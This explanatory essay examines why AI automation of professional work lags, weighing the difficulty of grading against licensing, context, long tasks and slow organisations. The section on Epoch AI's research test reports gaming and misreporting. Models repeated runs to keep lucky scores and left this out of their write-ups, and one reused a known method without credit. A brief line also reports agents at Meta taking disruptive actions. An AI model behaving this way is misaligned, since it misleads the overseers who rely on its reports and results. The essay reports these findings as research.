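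A success rate of 10.9 percent is useful because scientists can identify the successes through laboratory tests. If each design has the same independent chance of binding, a scientist who tests 20 designs has about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that works. At RFdiffusion's rate, she would need to test 11 for the same chance. A lawyer with 20 settlement memos, two of them excellent, would benefit much less from them if she couldn't tell which two were excellent.

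Computers can score protein designs much faster than laboratories can, but the score is only a proxy. On the MotifBench benchmark, 43.7 percent of designs by OpenAI's newest internal model met the shape requirements, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion. Nobody has yet confirmed this lead in a laboratory. Binding to a target is also a proxy, since a protein that binds may still be useless or dangerous as a drug. Finding that out takes a clinical trial, with the same delays as for any other drug.

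### Two unpublished papers

In most tests of whether AI can do AI research, the AI has to improve a number, such as a model's training speed. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test the parts of research that have no such number. They gave AI agents the central questions of two papers submitted to the 2026 NeurIPS conference. Neither paper was public, so the agents couldn't look up or remember the findings.

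One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for analysing tables no longer resemble the data it was built to handle. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, further credit for experiments and full access to the web. It could ask another copy of the model to review its drafts as a conference referee would, and could also use three outside AI reviewing tools.

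The agents completed the engineering. They fixed faults in rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers, although the researchers had to repair one bug in the software that ran the agents. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The original authors graded the papers as conference reviewers and rejected both, giving the personas paper an overall score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. They were impressed by the agents' reading of earlier research and said the agents' first ideas resembled their own. Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures in the work that followed.

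| Failure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Poor judgment about the standard for publication | Both agents drew conclusions from small tests on hand-picked or artificial data |
| Uncreative responses to problems | When reviewers criticised the research design, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats |
| Failure to backtrack | One agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no solution existed |
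| Poor awareness of resources | Both agents left more than half of their model credit unspent |
| Drifting from instructions | Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit |

Difficulty in grading doesn't explain some of these failures well. Page counts and remaining credit are easy to check. The copy acting as a referee graded the quality of the agents' research, and in fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. The AI reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents didn't know how to act on them.

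However, the AI reviews listed the most serious problems alongside many minor ones, and usually rated a paper a "weak reject" when the experts thought it was much worse. One of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendation too much weight.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could bring rapid progress if an AI reviewer could reliably judge research. Their experiment can't show whether their reviewer is reliable, because both papers it judged were bad. A reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right both times, but a model couldn't learn from it. A fairer test would include both strong and weak papers.

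Two papers are also a tiny sample. An agent that could write an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The low scores make bad luck a less likely explanation, and so does another run on the second question, which used GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. That agent also ran weak experiments and contributed nothing new, though it found realistic data. It managed its budget badly in a different way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days. Newer models may do better, but Hong found in November that none of the latest ones met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

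The graders may have been harsher because they knew AI had written the papers and preferred their own approach. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) found that scientists favour ideas that resemble their own. But that bias should have helped the agents at the start, when their ideas were like the authors'. The AI reviewers, which had no rival paper to defend, made many of the same criticisms. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they published the reviews so that others could check their interpretation.

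### A research problem with a score

If a lack of graders were the main problem, agents should do much better on research whose results they can measure. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of this on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Epoch asked each model to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours on a GPU, the type of chip that trains AI, and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO.

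On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When training times were similar, it achieved 15 percent of the gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The models could measure every method they tried, so the lack of a grader can't directly explain these results. But each score required a training run, and two runs of the same method could give different scores. Both models took advantage of this variation by repeating nearly identical runs and keeping the best results. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will make it look about 1.5 points better than it is. Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It barely mentioned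 these repeats in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own at all.

In contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Their agents started with ambitious claims and dropped them when the evidence was weak. The two experiments used different models and only a few runs, so the contrast may not hold up. Still, it suggests that adding a score to open-ended research can create the new problem of checking how the agent obtained the score.

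The cost of measurement may also explain why models are bad at this sort of work. Training a model on research problems of this size, with eight attempts at each, would take 24,000 GPU-hours per problem. That could be too expensive even if the developer could grade the attempts automatically.

Other results suggest that models also struggle to carry out an idea, even one they already know. Epoch tested two newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several unsuccessful experiments. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper to read, so better judgment about which idea to pursue wouldn't have been enough.

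This was a single research problem, and the results may soon be out of date. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### When the answer key is wrong

In theoretical physics, the best model was more accurate than some of the experts who set the questions. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. They asked for hard-to-guess numbers instead of formulas because comparing formulas would have required an AI judge, which might have made mistakes.

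GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of $2.33. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open model, got 27. Astra at first seemed to have made several more mistakes, but when the researchers consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Once the experts corrected them, Astra's answers to those problems all turned out to be right.

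Astra's score would have understated its ability if the answer key had not been corrected. Expert graders can also underrate a model that is better than they are. Physicists could correct the key because they knew from each disagreement which calculation to redo. Two litigators who disagree about a settlement have no calculation they can use to find out which of them made a mistake.

Even this method misses errors that the model and the expert share, because nothing prompts anyone to check again. Some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes shared errors more likely.

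Despite these scores, Chandra and colleagues could not point to a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by an AI agent working alone. They explain that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after somebody has chosen a theory, asked a good question about it and turned that question into a calculation. In their experience, agents asked for new problems dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting. They also find that when a problem is too hard, agents are bad at switching to an easier one that is still worth solving. They stress that these are impressions rather than measurements, but the difficulty with switching problems closely resembles the failure to backtrack in the NeurIPS experiment.

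### Opinion as a grader of research

Scientists can judge whether an idea is interesting, and a developer could train a model on their judgments. Evans tested this by inviting scientists who had written 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted before formal review) to rate ideas that AI had generated from their own work. Of those invited, 6,749 rated ideas for qualities such as novelty, feasibility and the chance of being true.

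AI judges agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings, even when they used the most advanced models. But after Evans trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, on those ratings, it outperformed the leading models by up to 27 percent and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. This is good evidence that a model can learn some of what scientists mean by taste.

It is less clear whether developers should want a model to learn this taste. The scientists valued an idea's chance of being true more than its novelty, so a model trained to match their preferences might propose safe variations on what they already do. The ratings also don't show which ideas would have worked, because the scientists didn't test them.

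AI has looked more capable in peer review of complete papers than it did in the NeurIPS experiment. Kirgis and colleagues describe two examples from 2025. Sakana AI's system, AI Scientist-v2, wrote three papers that entered blind review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and its developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. Another company, Intology, reported that its system, Zochi, had a paper accepted to the main programme of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. People had helped to prepare the manuscript and respond to the reviewers.

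These results show that, more than a year ago, AI could write papers that passed some forms of review. They are weaker evidence of how often it does good research. Sakana disclosed that it had submitted three papers, so readers know its success rate. But passing review is an imperfect measure of quality, because reviewers may have only a few hours, needn't check every line and often disagree, as the duplicate reviews at NeurIPS showed.

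Researchers could combine blind review with the depth of the NeurIPS experiment by paying specialists to spend several days reviewing a mixture of human-written and AI-written papers without telling them which were which. That would be expensive, and specialists might recognise the AI papers by their style.

### Work piling up at the testing stage

Scientists who use AI already report that testing can't keep up with ideas. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT surveyed more than 600 scientists in the US and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026).

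Suppose a laboratory comes up with ten hypotheses a month and can test eight, so its backlog grows by two a month. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses, the backlog grows by twelve a month, but the laboratory still tests eight. The extra hypotheses add nothing unless they are better than the old ones. Codreanu told Gamble that tasks AI may not yet do well still constrain discovery. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, similarly reports that AI helps less in the laboratory.

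The problem here differs from the one in law because an experiment can reliably test a hypothesis, but a laboratory can run only so many experiments. More equipment, staff or robots could reduce the backlog even if scientists' judgment did not improve. The survey measures scientists' beliefs about their backlogs, not the backlogs themselves. Google also has a commercial interest because it sells AI to scientists, although a finding that AI creates bottlenecks does little to promote its products.

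Checking the AI's output also takes time. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite the survey's finding that 46 percent of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its work. If one of these scientists saves seven hours, less than five and a quarter hours remain after checking.

Scientists seem to check AI output selectively. *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. On average, the scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the request required more scientific expertise. The messages can't show how much checking they did elsewhere, such as by rerunning an analysis or asking a colleague.

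AI could also make a long queue matter less by choosing better hypotheses to test. If the laboratory tests eight hypotheses a month and one in eight holds up, it makes one discovery a month. If AI chose hypotheses that were twice as likely to hold up, the same eight tests would produce two discoveries. Each result would also help train the AI, though it would learn slowly from eight results a month.

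## Other causes of slow automation, and what forecasts assume

A laboratory can have a reliable test for its hypotheses and still build up a backlog because it can't run the test fast enough. Obstacles that even perfect evaluation wouldn't remove, such as licensing rules or companies that are slow to reorganise, could also slow automation.

How much time we would save by solving grading depends on whether the obstacles come one after another or at the same time. Suppose that developing good graders for legal advice takes five years and changing the licensing rules takes six. If both happen at once, clients wait six years for automated advice, and having a perfect grader today wouldn't shorten the wait. If legislators won't start on the rules until good graders provide evidence of quality, clients wait eleven years, and having a perfect grader today would save them five.

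### What each explanation predicts

Weak grading predicts that AI will lag wherever good work is hard to recognise. The other explanations predict delays in different places.

| Possible cause | What it predicts that weak grading doesn't |
|---|---|
| Licensing and liability rules | Licensed work lags even when it's easy to check, and speeds up when the rules change |
| Private context | Models improve as soon as they can see a firm's records, with no better graders |
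| Long tasks | Models fail at long projects even when the result has a clear score |
| Clients who want a responsible person | Clients still ask for a person after AI has proved more accurate |
| Slow organisations | Startups automate a task years before large, old firms do |
| Less investment by AI companies | Small markets lag, and progress jumps when a company decides to spend money on them |

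Anthropic tested its AI model Claude by letting it run a small shop in its office, a long task with an easily measured result, profit. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* reports that Claude nevertheless lost money for months. Employees tricked it into stocking tungsten cubes and talked it into giving away goods. It started to make a profit only after Anthropic added a second AI system to act as chief executive.

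The same article, written in early 2026, compares two versions of a benchmark of professional work. In the first, where the steps were fixed, the latest models completed 64 to 78 percent of tasks in law, medicine, consulting and finance. In the second, where they had to work across several applications and complex files, the best succeeded about 25 percent of the time. They failed most often because they lost track of the task. Legal and financial work is no easier to grade in the first version, so the difficulty of grading is a poor explanation for the drop. Length alone may not explain it either, since success on the Remote Labor Index didn't fall as projects got longer. The article attributes the drop to "messiness", such as a client who was about to settle deciding to go to court.

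AI's lack of private context may also slow automation, but this is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that organisations never write down much of what they know, so AI may have to learn it separately in each one. Privacy worries also stop firms from sharing their data with AI companies. But when Epoch AI tested models on its own work, they fell short even with about as much context as a new employee would get.

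AI companies could afford much more expert grading. Having lawyers spend two hours on each of 100,000 settlement memos, at $200 an hour, would cost $40 million. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The grading would cost 0.04 percent of a year's revenue at that rate. If AI lags in law for lack of graded examples, that is partly because companies have chosen to spend elsewhere. They may have done so because improvement is easier to measure in other fields, in which case the difficulty of grading legal work is still part of the cause.

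### Four kinds of work

Comparing occupations can help separate the effect on automation of how hard work is to evaluate from the effect of licensing, because some work that is easy to check requires a licence and some work that is hard to check does not.

| Work | Can someone check it quickly? | Does it need a licence? | When AI should take over if grading is the main obstacle | When AI should take over if licensing is the main obstacle |
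|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Usually | Rarely | Early | Early |
| Software | Often | No | Early | Early |
| Renewing prescriptions | Mostly | Yes | Early | Late |
| Research and graphic design | Seldom | No | Late | Early |

**Customer service** should have been automated first on either view. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it would be "totally gone" (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*). But the number of call centre workers has fallen only 5.3 percent since its peak in December 2023, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026). At that rate, the number would take more than 30 years to halve.

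The decline may be speeding up, though. The number of workers has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after not doing so in any quarter since 2009, and the latest fall was the steepest. In middle-income countries, other white-collar work kept growing while call centres stalled or shrank, so call centres have probably lost more jobs than they would have without AI.

In the Philippines, contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, reaching 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). This doesn't necessarily contradict Revelio's figures, because the Philippine total includes work other than answering calls, and the global decline started in richer countries. AI may also help move jobs abroad. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that labour is easier to trade between countries when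 language is less of a barrier.

The Straits Times also cites a study in which AI assistance let customer support workers resolve 15 percent more issues an hour. If every call centre achieved this and the number of issues stayed the same, they would need 13 percent fewer workers. Replacing the workers altogether has been harder. *Where will call center workers go*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a person costs $2 to $10 per call and an AI agent would cost pennies. It attributes the delay to the technology not being good enough yet. Some companies dismissed their call centre staff and soon rehired them, and customers strongly prefer to deal with people.

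The difficulty of grading probably explains little of this, although call centres can measure the wrong thing. Their records may not distinguish a customer who gave up in frustration from one whose problem was solved.

AI has advanced quickly in software, where automatic tests are good and workers don't need a licence. This is weak evidence that ease of grading speeds automation, because software has other advantages. Code is already written down where a model can read it, and technology companies are used to adopting new systems.

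The employment figures are more informative. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records and found that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16 percent in occupations exposed to AI, such as software and customer service, relative to less exposed ones. Employment of experienced workers was stable. An August 2026 update put the fall at 19 percent, according to *The Wire* (2026), the news page of AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades predictions about AI.

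Experienced programmers may have kept their jobs because they do the design and reviewing that tests can't check. They may also know things about their company's systems that nobody has written down, so the figures fit either explanation. The effect on young people also seems limited so far. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. Graduates who couldn't get jobs in occupations exposed to AI may have found other work.

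A company with good tests and plenty of engineers may still be unable to replace its staff with AI. Meta abandoned a plan to reorganise around AI, which included cutting some teams by 60 percent, according to an Ars Technica report cited by AI Forecast Ledger. The report also described AI agents taking "large-scale, disruptive actions".

Prescription renewals are among the easier medical decisions to check, yet physicians in Utah's pilot were still approving every one after seven months. Licensing explains this better than the difficulty of checking does, since the pilot depended on a waiver of the state's rules. Radiologists have also kept their jobs, but they are a less clear example because their work is harder to check.

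**Research and graphic design** need no licence, so licensing can't explain why every model fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees.

Copywriting is a counterexample to the grading explanation. It needs no licence either, and no agreed test can show which of two advertisements is better written. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor name copywriters among the few occupations that have already lost many jobs. A client can read a draft in a minute and loses little if it's mediocre. Under the model of delegation described earlier, AI can therefore take over such work even when experts disagree about what is best.

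### How better evidence could weaken other obstacles

Some of the rival causes persist partly because grading is weak. An insurer that covers AI legal advice has to estimate how often the advice will lead to a claim. Suppose an average claim costs $500,000. If the insurer has seen 250 cases without an error, the rule for error-free samples shows only that the error rate is below about 1.2 percent, so a cautious insurer would have to allow for $6,000 in claims per case. After 3,000 error-free cases, it could allow for $500 per case. But the insurer needs someone who can recognise an error, and bad settlement advice may never produce an obvious one.

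Regulators face the same problem but can't charge for the risk. If they can't tell good systems from bad ones, they may reasonably insist that a licensed person stay responsible. Clients may want this too, because being able to blame a lawyer partly makes up for not being able to judge her advice. Reliable public tests could change both attitudes. They could also help managers in slow organisations, who struggle to justify a reorganisation if they can't show that the AI's work is good.

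However, good evidence doesn't always change the rules. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. Professionals also benefit financially from rules that keep out competitors, so they have less reason to welcome evidence that AI does their work well.

### Do organisations set the pace?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if the technology improves suddenly. Their main historical example is electricity. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had still done little for productivity. Factory owners gained little from swapping a steam engine for a motor, and much more from rearranging whole factories around production lines, which also meant hiring, training and managing workers differently.

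Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in AI. A survey in August 2024 found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. They also reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, which they attribute largely to safety. Another possibility is that newer methods didn't predict behaviour much better, which would give an organisation little reason to switch.

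Those who expect faster change reply that sufficiently capable AI would remove these obstacles itself. An AI system that can use a company's existing software, read its emails and ask colleagues questions could start work like a new employee, without any reorganisation. It could also help write the new procedures, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. If established firms still moved too slowly, new ones built around AI could undercut them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* likens people who expect to avoid the disruption to people who ignore a tsunami forecast because they live in a high-rise.

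Recent adoption gives this reply some support. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd reports that it was 5.7 percent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but according to Todd they had passed that by July. Organisations have therefore bought AI faster than expected, though buying it is much easier than reorganising a department around it.

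The reply is weaker where the obstacle is a law or a physical process. A more capable model can't make patients recover sooner in a clinical trial, and a startup needs the same licence as an old firm. For unlicensed office work, the disagreement is about whether AI can become good enough to fit into existing jobs as a human employee would. Call centres could provide an early test. If AI agents become reliable enough to handle most calls and companies still employ nearly as many people several years later, the evidence will favour Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

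### When forecasters expect AI to outperform professionals

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel surveyed in April and May predicted when AI would outperform very good professionals. To qualify, a system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as the human labour, and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beat an employee at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks.

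The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 80 percent gives roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050, so the headline date of 2050 makes the forecast seem more certain than it is.

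Licensing rules and slow organisations can't delay this milestone much, because reaching it doesn't require anyone to use the system for the work. The experts' late dates must mostly reflect doubts about what AI will be able to do at an acceptable cost. A single lagging occupation is also enough to keep a system from meeting the definition, so AI could outperform most lawyers and consultants many years before it qualifies.

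Weak grading could also delay the milestone because the question depends on whether most panellists agree that it has happened. If nobody can measure whether an AI system gives better strategic advice than a very good consultant, the panellists might still disagree years after it does.

The panel expected much faster progress in software. The median expert predicted that by 2030 AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a human expert eight hours, and the median superforecaster said 2028. For the end of 2026, the experts' median prediction was 3.4-hour tasks at the same success rate. METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

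### Which forecasts were too slow?

Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated it. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The table shows some of his results.

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
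| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that AI assists by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment by now (most forecasters) | Small | Small |

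Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics and code, where a machine can check the answer, and much closer on the wider economy. This fits the idea that AI advances fastest on checkable tasks, but slow adoption by organisations would produce the same pattern. The list contains no forecast of how well AI would do judgment-heavy work, so we can't tell from Todd's results whether forecasters underestimated progress in law or strategy.

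Even on checkable tasks, forecasters did not always underestimate progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. The median forecast for Cybench, a test of computer security skills, was 20 percentage points too low. The scenario *AI 2027* described unusually fast progress and overestimated the pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measured progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace they had described, and they later raised this to 75 percent.

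Predictions about jobs have more often been too early. Of the five predictions settled in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), the only one to come true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included predictions that radiologists would become obsolete, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025. The coding prediction failed even though code has good tests. Five is a small sample, and the website picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

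### Extending the trend to the professions

Todd says he failed to appreciate that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. A low score on a benchmark of professional work may therefore be a sign of rapid progress if it has recently doubled. He also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, and gave AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027. In mathematics, progress on benchmarks did extend to original research.

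That is encouraging for other fields, but a new proof can still be checked. Extending the trend from FrontierMath to legal advice assumes that the same progress will continue without a way to check the answers. The Remote Labor Index, which people grade, is a better starting point. If the ratio of successes to failures grew again by the same factor as it did from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, the top score would rise from 41 to about 72 percent. That forecast would apply to freelance projects such as animation and product design, and much less to advice whose quality a client can't judge.

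A forecast of automation also has to account for the other obstacles. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that by 2035 AI will write settlement memos that law firm partners would accept, a 60 percent chance that the rules will let it advise clients directly, and a 70 percent chance that firms or startups will have built a reliable service around it. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 29 percent. They probably aren't independent, because better memos would give legislators more reason to change the rules and startups more reason to build the service. If the rules were certain to change once partners accepted the memos, the chance would rise to 49 percent.
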